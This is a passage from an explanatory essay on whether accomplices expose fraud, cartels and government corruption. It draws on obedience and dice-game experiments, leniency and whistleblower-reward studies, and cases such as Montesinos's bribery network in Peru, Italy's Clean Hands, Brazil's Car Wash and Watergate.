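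These compliance rates depend heavily on the task. In an earlier experiment, described in *Defying unjust authority* (2010), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person who kept failing a test. Only 30% continued to the end. Insulting someone face to face may be harder than writing a misleading advertisement whose victims are still unknown. False accounting is more like writing the advertisement, because the accountant rarely meets the investors who will lose money.

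Accomplices may obey mainly because they feel obliged to, even when they feel responsible for what they are doing. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* reports two experiments on obedience. Participants were more willing to kill insects in an electric coffee grinder when the experimenter demanded it than when he asked. Those who obeyed were upset and still said they felt highly responsible. The researchers concluded that a sense of obligation explained the results better than the common view that people hand responsibility to the person giving the order. Sullivan's promise to take responsibility suggests that he held that view. If the findings apply to accomplices, reminding them that they are responsible may not be enough to make them stop.

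### How partners affect dishonesty

Accomplices also face pressure from people at their own level. Someone who refuses may cost a colleague a bonus or expose them to prosecution, so loyalty can make a dishonest act feel generous. The HealthSouth controller appealed to this feeling by warning that innocent people would lose their jobs.

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) used a dice game to test the effect of working together. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that number, then also rolled in private and reported a number. If the two numbers matched, the round was worth that many euros to each player; otherwise it was worth nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds. Honest pairs would match, on average, in one round out of six, or 16.7%.

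The 20 pairs in the main version reported matches in 81.5% of rounds. This is 4.9 times the rate expected from honest play, or 389% higher, not 489% higher as stated in the abstract. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55% of rounds. If true matches occurred as often as expected, players falsely reported matches for about 78% of their non-matching rolls when they worked in pairs, compared with 46% when they worked alone.

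Part of the difference seems to come from a wish to help the partner. When the second player received €1 every round regardless of the result, so that only the first player profited from lying, pairs still reported matches in about 41% of rounds. Partners also seemed to give each other permission to lie. In the main version, five first players reported a six in all 20 rounds, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 second players did so.

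Weisel and Shalvi repeated the game in Britain and got similar results. They also added £2 to every payoff, so that players earned something even without a match. Lying appeared to fall, although the difference was only marginally significant. This is weak evidence that people cheat less when they can be honest and still earn something, which fits Vinson's fear of losing her only secure income.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. In *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the main version and stressed the importance of context. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026) describe those results as weaker but in the same direction. They also ran a modified version with 144 people in Hungary, mostly students, and found no significant cheating unless a win also produced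 a donation to charity. A dishonest partner made no significant difference either. But the partner was a computer program posing as a person, and it cheated only by reporting high numbers more often, so participants may not have noticed. The sums were also small, and inflation reduced their value over the four years of the experiment.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) provides the best overall estimate, combining 123 versions of such experiments with 10,923 participants. On average, groups took about 36% of the dishonest gains available to them. The results ranged from almost 0% to 96%, so the 2015 experiment was near the dishonest end. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased over successive rounds. This is some evidence that accomplices draw each other in gradually.

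Groups lied less when their dishonesty harmed a third party. In most of these experiments, lying took money only from the research budget, whereas fraud takes it from investors, customers or employers. People may therefore be less willing to join a fraud than the dice games suggest, at least when they can see who will lose money. The games also left out punishment, which gives partners in real schemes another reason to protect each other, because anyone who confesses endangers the rest. A prosecutor can weaken that reason by offering enough leniency to make confessing first worthwhile.

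### What speaking up costs

Even accomplices who overcome these pressures have reason to expect trouble if they talk. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 notable whistleblowers, 57–67% suffered retaliation. Employers dismissed 20–30% of them unjustly, and 13–23% received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. The ranges again reflect unclear cases.

The whistleblowers knew these risks. Fear of retaliation discouraged them from speaking in at least 43% of cases, social pressure in at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. The true shares could be much higher, because in about a third of cases or more it was unclear whether a given factor played a role. Since these people spoke anyway, the same worries were presumably stronger or more common among colleagues who stayed silent.

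At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, while money played a part in 27% of cases and a grudge in at least a third. The researchers compared several accounts of each case to guard against flattering self-descriptions. Moral motives cannot be the main difference between whistleblowers and accomplices who stay, because many who stay also have scruples. Vinson's were strong enough for her to draft a resignation letter. Whether someone stays or blows the whistle may depend more on what they have already done, how much they could bear to lose and whether they know someone who will listen.

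At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. If accomplices behave the same way, their leak rate is highest soon after they learn of the fraud and then falls, rather than staying constant as Grimes assumed. An accomplice who has kept quiet for several quarters may be unlikely to talk until something changes, such as the start of an investigation. But the sample contains at most ten accomplices, and an innocent colleague has less reason to delay than an accomplice.

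Early reports did not usually end the wrongdoing quickly. Among the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the median duration was about three years. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside it. This suggests that the first person they told often did nothing useful. Because Beri and Baker included only people whose reports eventually succeeded, the typical whistleblower probably finds it even harder to get anyone to act.

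### Refusing without reporting

Refusal is an attractive compromise for someone who wants no part in a fraud but fears the consequences of exposing it, because it doesn't require reporting colleagues. The treasurer who quit HealthSouth apparently did this, as did the Bankers National executive who resigned in the Equity Funding case, and both frauds continued.

The Dutch experiment also suggests, though weakly, that people refuse more often than they report. About 21 students refused and 14 reported the researcher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cases are stronger evidence, because accomplices who objected, resigned or stopped work seldom told anyone outside the scheme. Quiet refusals are also less likely than reports to be recorded, so the true gap is probably wider.

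Workplace surveys can hide this gap by defining reporting broadly. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe one in which American government employees said whether they had seen illegal or wasteful activity and whether they had reported it. Telling an immediate supervisor counted as reporting, just as telling the police or the press did. Such a survey could have counted Vinson as having reported the fraud, because she took her concerns to Sullivan, who was one of the people behind it.

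People who believe a replacement is waiting also have less reason to refuse. Suppose an accountant thinks there is a 90% chance that someone else will make the false entries if she won't. If she refuses, she may lose her job for only a 10% chance of preventing the entries. She may be right, but her reasoning can also be self-fulfilling. If all the accountants in a department comply because they expect the others to, the organisers never discover that nobody was willing. The high refusal rate among students who saw two others refuse suggests that open refusals can break this pattern, though the students may just have been embarrassed to obey in front of those who had refused. Open refusal is not always enough. Some German policemen openly declined to take part in mass shootings in the Second World War, and their units carried on without them.

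The Dutch figures give a rough idea of how much reports can achieve when organisers can replace anyone who refuses. Suppose the researcher keeps asking students until he has enough messages, each student decides independently, and the ethics committee stops him at the first report. The chance that someone reports him before he has enough is about 11% if he needs one message and about 90% if he needs 20. The reporting rate might be much lower in a company, where reporting takes far more than ticking a box. If it were a tenth as high and the other objectors refused quietly, the chance of a report before the twentieth message would fall to about 22%.

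## Does fear of defection prevent schemes?

Fear of defection probably prevents some schemes, especially where the law rewards people for talking. American accounting fraud may have become 12–22% less likely after the government began paying for tips, and the United States seems to have had fewer price-fixing cartels after it promised not to prosecute the first member to confess. These estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe crimes that did not happen.

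The number of schemes prevented by fear of defection is the largest unknown in the record. Even a survey of accountants would miss someone who considers falsifying the accounts but never approaches his colleagues because he can't trust any of them with the secret. Changes in the law offer the best test. If a new law makes accomplices more likely to talk and nothing else changes, any fall in the number of schemes is due to fear of what accomplices might do. But researchers still have to infer that fall from the schemes that come to light.

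### The confession game

A price-fixing cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Every member is an accomplice, so cartel cases don't present the usual difficulty of separating accomplices from other insiders. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess escapes punishment while the others are punished. The United States has had such a programme since 1978, but it achieved little until the Department of Justice revised it in August 1993. Leniency programmes now exist in 61 of the 66 jurisdictions whose competition authorities report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

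A game with invented payoffs shows how leniency works. Companies A and B have formed a cartel that will earn each of them another $10 million if it survives. The authorities have a 10% chance of discovering it on their own, in which case each company loses those profits and pays a $20 million fine. If both stay silent, each can expect to gain $7 million (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20).

Without leniency, a confession by either company costs both of them $20 million, so neither has any reason to confess. With leniency, a company that confesses alone pays nothing, and if both confess at once, each pays half the fine. A's payoffs, in millions of dollars, are then:

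| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | +7 | −20 |
| A confesses | 0 | −10 |

A does better by staying silent only if it trusts B to do the same. If *q* is the chance that B confesses, A's expected payoff is 7 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q* if it stays silent and −10 × *q* if it confesses. Confessing is the better choice once *q* exceeds 7/17, or about 41%. Leniency therefore gives each company a reason to worry that the other will confess, but a cartel whose members trust each other can survive it.

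An investigation can break up a cartel even when its members trust each other. Once the chance of discovery passes one in three, the expected fine exceeds the expected profits, and A should confess whatever B does. A large enough reward has the same effect without an investigation. If A could confess alone and collect B's $20 million fine, it would earn far more than the $7 million it could expect from staying silent.

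Extra members also make the cartel more fragile. Suppose each of A's partners has an independent 10% chance of confessing and the payoffs stay the same. The risk that somebody else confesses is 10% with one partner and 47% with six, which is past the tipping point. When only the first to confess escapes punishment, A has a reason to hurry if someone else might speak. In the laboratory game about pots of money, by contrast, people with only an altruistic reason to speak did so less often when someone else could do it for them.

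Leniency can also backfire, because the prospect of a reduced penalty makes joining a cartel less risky. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, modelled this effect alongside the gain in enforcement and concluded that the gain is larger in a well-designed policy. Data are needed to determine whether actual programmes reduce the number of cartels.

### Inferring hidden cartels from known ones

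Authorities may discover fewer cartels because fewer exist or because cartels have become harder to find. The timing of changes in discoveries after a reform helps to distinguish these explanations.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 cartels form each year, that the authorities discover 10% of active cartels each year, and that cartels never end in any other way. There will then be 200 active cartels and 20 discoveries a year. A reform could change the number of discoveries in several ways:

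| Discoveries per year | Chance of discovery doubles | Formation halves | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Year 1 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Year 5 | 28 | 17 | 22 |
| Year 10 | 23 | 14 | 14 |
| Eventually | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Better detection immediately increases discoveries of cartels, because investigators start to clear a backlog of old ones. If discoveries later fall below their original level, fewer cartels are probably forming. The later fall is stronger evidence of this because some cartels break up undiscovered. Better detection would catch some of them before they broke up, which would permanently raise discoveries unless fewer cartels formed.

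*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) applied a model based on this kind of reasoning to every American cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years that included the 1993 reform. The tests supported the idea that leniency both makes cartels easier to detect and discourages companies from forming them. This is the best evidence that fear of accomplices prevents real schemes, but it is indirect. Discoveries would also rise and then fall if the surviving cartels learned to hide better, or if other penalties increased at about the same time.

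The European evidence is weaker. Brenner (2009) studied the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme and found no significant increase in deterrence, as Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) note in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*. His data ended in 2003, only a year after the Commission substantially revised the programme, so his result may reflect a poor early design more than the effect of leniency in general.

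Cartels often last a long time. Those that the Commission discovered between 1985 and 2011 had lasted more than eight years on average. If a cartel's risk of ending was the same every year, that risk was at most about 12%. The yearly chance of discovery was probably lower, because some cartels break up for other reasons. Even with a 12% risk of ending each year, more than a quarter of cartels would last a decade.

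A successful leniency programme may raise, rather than lower, the average duration of the cartels that investigators find. If fear of defection breaks up the least stable cartels or keeps them from forming, the ones left to discover are those whose members trust each other most, and these may last longer.

### When cartel members confess

Cartel members expose a far larger share of known schemes than accomplices in corporate fraud do. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the OECD, cites a review of the European Commission's cartel decisions between 2006 and 2017. All but two of the investigations had begun with a company seeking immunity. In Spain, 36 of 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 were based on leniency applications, and eight more came from inspections that followed such applications. In the class-action sample of corporate frauds, employees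 revealed 12% of the frauds, and most of those employees were probably not accomplices.

The rewards for confessing help to explain the difference. The company that confessed to a European cartel in car batteries avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*, a law firm's review of cartel cases. Vinson at WorldCom confessed in the hope of becoming a witness, but went to prison. The comparison somewhat overstates how readily cartel members confess, though. An authority that receives plenty of confessions may stop looking for cartels itself, which raises the share of its cases that come from confessions. And new directors or lawyers who never took part in the cartel may be the ones who decide that a company will confess.

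Many confessions also come too late to stop anything. Sokol, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, reports that the economists Jun Zhou and Dennis Gärtner examined 16 years of European Commission decisions and found that conspirators often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. In the United States, an estimated 80–90% of applications arrive after the Department of Justice has opened an investigation. The game predicts this, since companies that trust each other have little reason to confess until discovery becomes likely.

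Most of these confessions therefore expose a cartel late, or at best speed up an investigation that might have succeeded anyway. They could still prevent other cartels, because a company that expects a partner to confess eventually must also expect a fine, even if the cartel runs its full course, and may decide not to join.

### A laboratory test

In a laboratory, researchers can count every cartel, including those that no authority would have found. Bigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in Stockholm and Rome in 2007 with 390 participants. Each played a company competing with one other, and pairs stayed together for several rounds on average. Each player earned 100 points a round if both charged the competitive price and 180 if both charged the best cartel price. But a player who secretly undercut the cartel price could earn 296 and leave the other with 20.

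At the start of each round, the players chose whether to discuss prices. If both agreed, they counted as a cartel. In most versions of the game, a cartel faced a 10% chance of discovery each round and a fine of 200 points per player. Players could also report the cartel themselves, either secretly before they saw their partner's price or openly afterwards.

Bigoni and colleagues compared four sets of rules. Under the first, cartels were legal. Under "fines only", a player who reported the cartel still paid the full fine. Under "leniency", a player who reported alone paid no fine, and under "reward", that player also received the partner's fine.

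| | Cartels legal | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a cartel that formed one in a given round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Average share of pairs in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Players who secretly reported when they undercut their partner | – | 0.2% | 70% | 90% |

The first row is the best measure of prevention. Leniency cut the formation of cartels by more than two-fifths compared with fines alone, even though the authorities' own chance of discovering a cartel stayed at 10%. The fall must have come from changes in what the players could gain by reporting and what they feared from each other. Fines and the risk of discovery had already cut formation by more than half, so outside enforcement prevented more cartels than adding leniency did.

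Leniency also destroyed trust between partners. With fines but no leniency, players immediately re-formed nearly 40% of the cartels that had been broken up. With leniency, they almost never re-formed a cartel that one of them had betrayed.

The reward did not reduce the number of cartels further, but most players who formed one now did so to betray their partner and collect the money. They reported 94% of these cartels, and prices fell to the competitive level. Leniency alone did not significantly lower average prices compared with having no law, because the cartels that still formed were more stable and charged more. A policy can therefore prevent many schemes without reducing the total harm much.

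Under fines only, 29% of players whose partner had undercut them reported the cartel openly, even though they lost 200 points by doing so. Presumably they wanted revenge. An organiser may have more to fear from an accomplice who has been cheated than from one who only feels guilty.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In Rome, the share of players who tried to form a cartel at their first opportunity was 71% when there were only fines and 22% under leniency. In Stockholm it fell from 66% to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Bigoni and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which rewards deterred cartels no more than leniency did. The players were also students playing for about €25, so they weren't risking their careers or facing a partner they had known for 20 years.

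### Fewer confessions since 2015

If leniency prevents cartels, a successful programme should eventually receive fewer confessions. Lapenta reports that leniency applications fell by 58% in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021. They then recovered to 383 worldwide in 2023, the most since 2016, according to the OECD (2025), before falling by 20% in 2024. In France they have grown by an average of 45% a year since 2020, according to LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026).

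The pandemic explains part of the dip. In 2020, according to the OECD, surprise inspections fell by 64% and applications by 46%. Companies that don't expect a visit from investigators have less reason to confess. But applications had already fallen by 42% between 2015 and 2019.

The optimistic explanation is that large fines early in the decade deterred companies from forming cartels. Lapenta doubts this, citing studies which found that the share of undetected cartels in Europe and the United States was high and had stayed fairly stable for decades. A more pessimistic possibility is that authorities came to rely on confessions and neglected their own investigations, which would have made it safer for companies to stay silent and eventually reduced confessions.

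Lawsuits by customers may also discourage companies from confessing, because a company that is immune from fines may still have to compensate the people it overcharged. If each company in the confession game must pay $8 million in damages once the cartel becomes public, A should confess only if it thinks B is at least 59% likely to confess, compared with 41% without damages. Making wrongdoers compensate their victims can therefore help the wrongdoers trust each other.

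Lapenta thinks none of these explanations is enough on its own, so the decline isn't evidence that leniency prevents cartels or that it has stopped preventing them.

### Paying for tips about fraud

An employee who reports a fraud usually gets no immunity comparable to a cartel member's, but since 2011 the SEC has offered money. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a person whose tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10–30% of what the government collects. Berger and Lee count 328 awards totaling more than $1.3 billion, an average of about $4 million each.

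The law covered all listed American companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee used companies that were already exposed to similar state laws. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own versions of the federal False Claims Act that rewarded informants and covered financial fraud. If one of these states' pension funds owned shares in a company, false accounts at that company could count as fraud against the state, so its employees could already earn a reward before 2011. For employees of other companies, the reward was new.

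The researchers compared how the two groups changed when Dodd-Frank took effect. They could not observe fraud directly, so they used the F-score, which estimates the probability of manipulation from patterns in a company's published accounts. At companies newly exposed to rewards, this probability fell by 12–22% relative to the others. The state laws had already reduced it by 11.5%, and by more where the rewards were larger.

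*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), an article by the accounting researchers Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, supports the same conclusion. But accounts that look less suspicious don't prove there is less fraud. Managers may have become more cautious about borderline choices that were never fraudulent, or shifted their manipulation to areas the score doesn't cover.

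If Berger and Lee's estimate is roughly right, rewards prevent more frauds than employees expose. The middle of their range is a 17% fall in fraud, while employees expose only about 4–6% of the estimated total of corporate frauds, which includes those that stay hidden. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different periods and methods, but it suggests that a count of successful whistleblowers leaves out most of their effect on fraud.

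Some of this prevention had causes other than organisers failing to find willing helpers. Berger and Lee suggest that honest managers also tightened their controls, so that they could find and correct any fraud before an employee reported it. People who aren't accomplices can also inform in return for the SEC's rewards, so a fraudster who fears being reported must worry about everyone who might notice the false accounts.

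In July 2025 the US Department of Justice began offering rewards to individuals who report price-fixing and related crimes, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains. The department relies on the Postal Service's legal power to pay rewards, so the crime must affect the Postal Service in some way. It must also lead to a conviction and a fine of at least $1 million. The rules exclude anyone who coerced others into the scheme or was clearly its leader or originator, but people who played a lesser role may still qualify. An employee may therefore profit by exposing a cartel their company belongs to.

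These rewards are paid only after a conviction, which may take years. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced another programme, for fraud, that pays an up-front award when a tip leads to criminal charges (*Justice Department Announces Innovative Whistleblower Rewards Program to Combat Fraud*, 2026). Faster payment could matter a great deal to someone who expects to lose their job, but it is too early to know whether either programme deters anyone.

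### What one bank leak did to other banks

A leak can also deter people unconnected to the scheme it exposes. In 2002 Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, copied confidential customer records. He later sold the data on German customers to Germany's intelligence service for about €4.2 million. The public learned of the leak on 14 February 2008, when police raided the premises of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post, and detained him on charges of tax evasion.

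In early 2008, customer data leaked from a bank in a tax haven, apparently for the first time. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2017) compared foreign deposits in 15 havens with those in 23 other banking centres. Deposits in the two groups had grown at similar rates for two years. In the first quarter of 2008, deposits in the havens almost stopped growing while those in the other centres kept growing quickly, which left the havens more than 10% behind. Deposits that banks held with each other, which have little to do with tax evasion, showed no such gap.

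Investors also expected the leak to hurt other banks. Shares in Swiss banks that later admitted to helping tax evaders, or came under American investigation for it, fell by 2.2% in four days, adjusted for market movements. Shares in the banks that came under investigation fell by 6.1%, while those in Swiss banks with no known role in evasion did not fall unusually. The first big American case against a Swiss bank can't explain the timing of the fall, because it began only that August.

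Later leaks had much less effect, although they attracted as much public interest. They coincided with a relative fall in haven deposits of about 2.5 percentage points and little clear movement in share prices. Johannesen and Stolper conclude that customers and bankers learned from the first leak about a risk they had overlooked, and that later leaks only confirmed it. If so, a leak's deterrent effect depends partly on how surprising it is.

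Customers who moved their deposits may not have paid the tax on them. Some may have bought shares or property instead, and deposits make up only about a quarter of the financial wealth in tax havens. The study is therefore good evidence that leaks frighten people who rely on secrecy, but weaker evidence that leaks lead them to act honestly.

### Conscience or money

All of these studies measure responses to a change in incentives or perceived risk, such as the changes for American executives in August 1993 and for employees outside the 17 states in 2011. None shows that accomplices became more scrupulous. Larger state rewards had a larger effect, which suggests that money was a motive, as does Kieber's sale. In the laboratory, almost no player who undercut a partner reported the cartel when reporting was costly, but most did when it was free.

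Conscience may still help rewards work. Most of the notable whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had moral motives, and a reward may let people like them act on those motives without ruining their families. An organiser has reason to fear a bookkeeper who would talk for money, for principle or for both, and can't easily tell these motives apart.

The fraud estimate can fill part of the gap in the invented example of 100 known frauds, 30 of them stopped by insiders, and 200 hidden ones. If rewards reduced fraud by 17%, there would have been about 361 frauds without them, and fear of informants prevented 61. Insiders would then deserve credit for stopping 91 of the 361, or about 25%, rather than 10%. They would share the credit for 61 of those 91 with the law, which made it plausible that employees would act without any of them having to.

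Even Berger and Lee's comparison leaves out the effect of fear that existed before the law changed. Someone planning a fraud in 2010 already had to worry about a bookkeeper with scruples or a grudge, and any frauds that this worry prevented are missing from both sides of the comparison.

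## How often have insiders broken open government corruption?

Nobody seems to have counted how often insiders break open government corruption. The closest thing to a count comes from Italy, where investigators exposed several thousand instances of corruption over two decades while politicians and businesspeople reported almost none, according to Vannucci (2009), *The Controversial Legacy of 'Mani Pulite'*. Even if "almost none" means 20 reports and "several thousand" means only 3,000 cases, these insiders reported fewer than 1% of the cases. The best-known scandals suggest that accomplices seldom expose a corrupt network themselves, but that many talk once the police have arrested one of them.

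### Peru under Montesinos

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990 and put Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army officer and lawyer for drug dealers, in effective charge of the intelligence service. Montesinos bribed judges, legislators and media owners, and kept receipts. These allowed McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, to compare what he paid each group between 1998 and 2000:

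| Whom he bribed | Typical monthly bribe | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000 (a rough estimate) | Three of the five Supreme Court judges, and some lower ones |
| Legislators | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten of the 69 opposition members |
| Television owners | $500,000–1.5 million at the three biggest private channels | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

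These prices are a rare measure of how replaceable accomplices were. If a legislator refused, Montesinos could buy another, so no single legislator could demand a high price. He bought 17, of whom 12 joined Fujimori's party and five stayed in their own parties as informants. But a single television owner who refused could expose him to millions of viewers, however many other owners he had bought. The owners were also richer than judges, which may explain part of the gap, but many were deep in debt and needed the money.

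Montesinos could not enforce these bargains in court, so he enforced them in other ways. He paid in monthly instalments and checked the news broadcasts to make sure the owners kept their word. One channel signed a contract that let him review each day's news before it aired. Legislators signed a receipt, a request to join Fujimori's party and a promise to follow his instructions. He also filmed many of the meetings, which gave him proof against anyone who turned on him and against Fujimori.

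Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of the second-largest channel, later said he had turned down $19 million for control of his news programmes. In 1997 his channel reported that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary and that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press. The government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher's refusal caused protests in Lima and criticism abroad, but the channel was soon broadcasting government propaganda.

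Montesinos never bought Channel N, a small cable channel. Its owners, who also ran the old and financially sound newspaper *El Comercio*, may have been unwilling to sell, and he seems to have thought the channel's audience too small to matter. On 14 September 2000 Fernando Olivera, an opposition congressman, played a tape at a press conference that showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly. Montesinos ordered the owners of the other channels to play it down, but they soon broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

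It is unclear who took the tape from Montesinos's office. *Es paradójico que Montesinos se manifieste sobre obtención de vídeos* (Congress of Peru, 2004) records his complaint that someone had paid an official $100,000 for it. If he was right, an insider, though not necessarily an accomplice, exposed the network for money. The leak clearly cut the scheme short, since Fujimori had just begun a five-year term and at least one congressman had promised to serve him for all of it.

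More than 1,400 people later faced criminal charges for their part in the network. Even if each had been involved for only a year, one effective leak among them would be a rate of about 0.07% per person per year. Others had leaked before, as the report about the tortured agents shows, but their leaks did not bring Montesinos down.

### Italy's Clean Hands

Italy's Clean Hands investigation began with a small bribe. In February 1992 Luca Magni, who ran a cleaning company, told the police that Mario Chiesa, the Socialist manager of a Milan hospice, was demanding money for a contract. The police gave Magni marked banknotes and arrested Chiesa after he took them. The bribe was seven million lire, or about €3,500, according to The Local.

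Chiesa kept quiet for about five weeks. By then investigators had found his secret bank accounts, and the Socialist leader, Bettino Craxi, had dismissed him as a lone rogue. Chiesa then began to name others, who named more. Within about two years the investigation had reached six former prime ministers, more than 500 members of parliament and several thousand officials. The main governing parties collapsed or changed radically.

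The system they had run was decades old. A businessman quoted by Vannucci said that one public body's bribes had been standardised for at least 20 years. The manager of a building firm recalled that when he took the job, he received a booklet listing the bribes the firm owed. He felt he was inheriting obligations rather than committing a crime.

Earlier investigations in Milan had uncovered parts of this system without setting off a chain of confessions. Manzi (2024), in *Judicial Populism and Corruption Prosecutions in the Mani Pulite Operation*, attributes much of the difference to how prosecutors treated the people who paid. Prosecutors had usually regarded bribes as something officials forced on reluctant businesses. Antonio Di Pietro, the leading prosecutor, argued that anyone who joined the system had accepted its rules and was equally responsible. Businesspeople now risked prosecution,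 and prosecutors could offer them lesser charges in return for evidence. As in a cartel with a leniency programme, each suspect also had to worry that another would confess first.

Critics objected that prosecutors kept suspects in jail to make them confess, and several prominent suspects killed themselves. Manzi counts 1,254 convictions. But in 2000 Gherardo Colombo, one of the prosecutors, predicted that about 2,200 of 3,200 defendants would escape conviction because the time limits for prosecution would run out. Parliament then made prosecution harder by decriminalising some false accounting in 2002 and shortening the time limits for many crimes, including corruption, in 2005.

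Corruption convictions in Italy fell from 1,714 in 1996 to 239 in 2006. Part of the fall must reflect the end of the Clean Hands cases. Vannucci argues that corruption had also become safer, citing surveys that suggested Italians thought it was getting worse. Such surveys are weak evidence, because years of scandal can make people more suspicious even when officials behave better. Still, Piercamillo Davigo, another of the prosecutors, said that "we caught only the slowest prey," and the surviving networks probably did learn from the investigation.

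### Brazil's Car Wash

Brazil's Car Wash investigation began as an inquiry into black-market money dealers, one of whom operated from a petrol station in Brasília. In March 2014 the police arrested one dealer, Alberto Youssef, and found that he had bought a luxury car for Paulo Roberto Costa, a former director of the state oil company, Petrobras. Later that year, both men agreed to cooperate. They described how construction companies had bribed Petrobras managers and politicians in return for contracts.

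Odebrecht, the largest of those companies, held out longer. The police arrested its chief executive, Marcelo Odebrecht, in June 2015, and a court later sentenced him to 19 years and four months in prison, according to Chambers' *Supreme Federal Court annuls all procedural acts taken against former Odebrecht CEO*. Early in 2016 the police arrested Maria Lúcia Tavares, a secretary who had processed bribes, and she explained how the company ran a secret department just to pay them. By the end of the year, nearly 80 executives had made plea deals and Odebrecht had pleaded guilty in the United States. It admitted paying about $788 million in bribes in 12 countries since 2001, so the scheme had run for about 15 years before its staff began to confess.

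A leak then damaged the investigation itself. Someone obtained private messages between the prosecutors and Sérgio Moro, the judge in many of the cases. According to The Brazilian Report, the messages showed Moro advising the prosecutors on their next steps. Moro had convicted Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former president. In March 2021, about a month after the authorities announced the end of the Car Wash task force, a Supreme Court judge overturned Lula's two convictions (Parr, Morgan and colleagues, 2021, *Lava Jato's Legacy in Peril, or Righting Prosecutorial and Judicial Wrongs*). The court also found that Moro had been biased. Lula became president again in 2023.

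In September 2023 another Supreme Court judge, José Antonio Dias Toffoli, barred Brazilian courts from using any evidence from Odebrecht's settlement. He ruled that prosecutors had dealt with their American and Swiss counterparts without going through the proper channels, as Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Judicial Annulment of the Odebrecht Settlement Evidence in Brazil* (2023) explains. Transparency International – Brazil's *Briefing Paper on Brazil's Implementation of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026) disputes this, noting that the justice ministry later found formal requests. Transparency International is not a neutral observer, because Toffoli had ordered an investigation of its Brazilian branch, but it documents the consequences in detail:

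- By mid-2024, at least 115 Car Wash targets had used Toffoli's rulings to challenge investigations or convictions.
- At least 28 people and companies facing cases abroad, including former presidents of Panama and Peru, had obtained similar rulings.
- A court had to return about $5 million to a former Petrobras manager whom it had earlier convicted of taking bribes.
- By February 2026 Odebrecht had paid only 6.5% of the penalties in its Brazilian settlement, and a provisional deal would halve what it owed.

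The full Supreme Court had not heard the appeals against the 2023 ruling by March 2026. In May 2024 Toffoli also annulled the proceedings against Marcelo Odebrecht, but Notícias ao Minuto's *Brazil's Supreme Court overturns Lava Jato rulings against Odebrecht* reports that he left in place the plea bargain in which Odebrecht had admitted his guilt. Even detailed confessions may therefore lead to little lasting punishment if courts later reject the way prosecutors obtained them, though the rulings don't show that the confessions were false.

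### Watergate

In June 1972 a security guard at the Watergate building in Washington noticed tape on a door lock and called the police, who caught five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices. The men were working for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign. His aides spent the next months hiding the connection, which required help from many officials.

Some of those officials refused. Nixon's counsel, John Dean, asked the CIA's deputy director to have the agency pay the burglars. The deputy director refused, so Dean turned to Nixon's personal lawyer, who raised the money from donors. In September Dean gave the head of the tax service a list of Nixon's opponents to investigate. With the treasury secretary's support, the tax chief locked the list in his safe and did not start the investigations. His refusal worked, probably because nobody outside the tax service could easily do its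 job.

Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, secretly guided *Washington Post* reporter Bob Woodward on the Watergate story. Felt was overseeing the FBI's investigation and had no part in the cover-up. His help kept the story in the news when few other newspapers were pursuing it, but Nixon still won 49 of the 50 states in November 1972.

Accomplices did more damage. In March 1973 the burglar James McCord, facing a long prison sentence, told the judge that witnesses had lied and that the defendants had been pressured to stay silent. Dean, who had helped run the cover-up, began talking to prosecutors in April. In June he told the Senate that Nixon was involved. It was his word against the president's until July, when a former White House aide, Alexander Butterfield, revealed under questioning that Nixon had recorded his own conversations.

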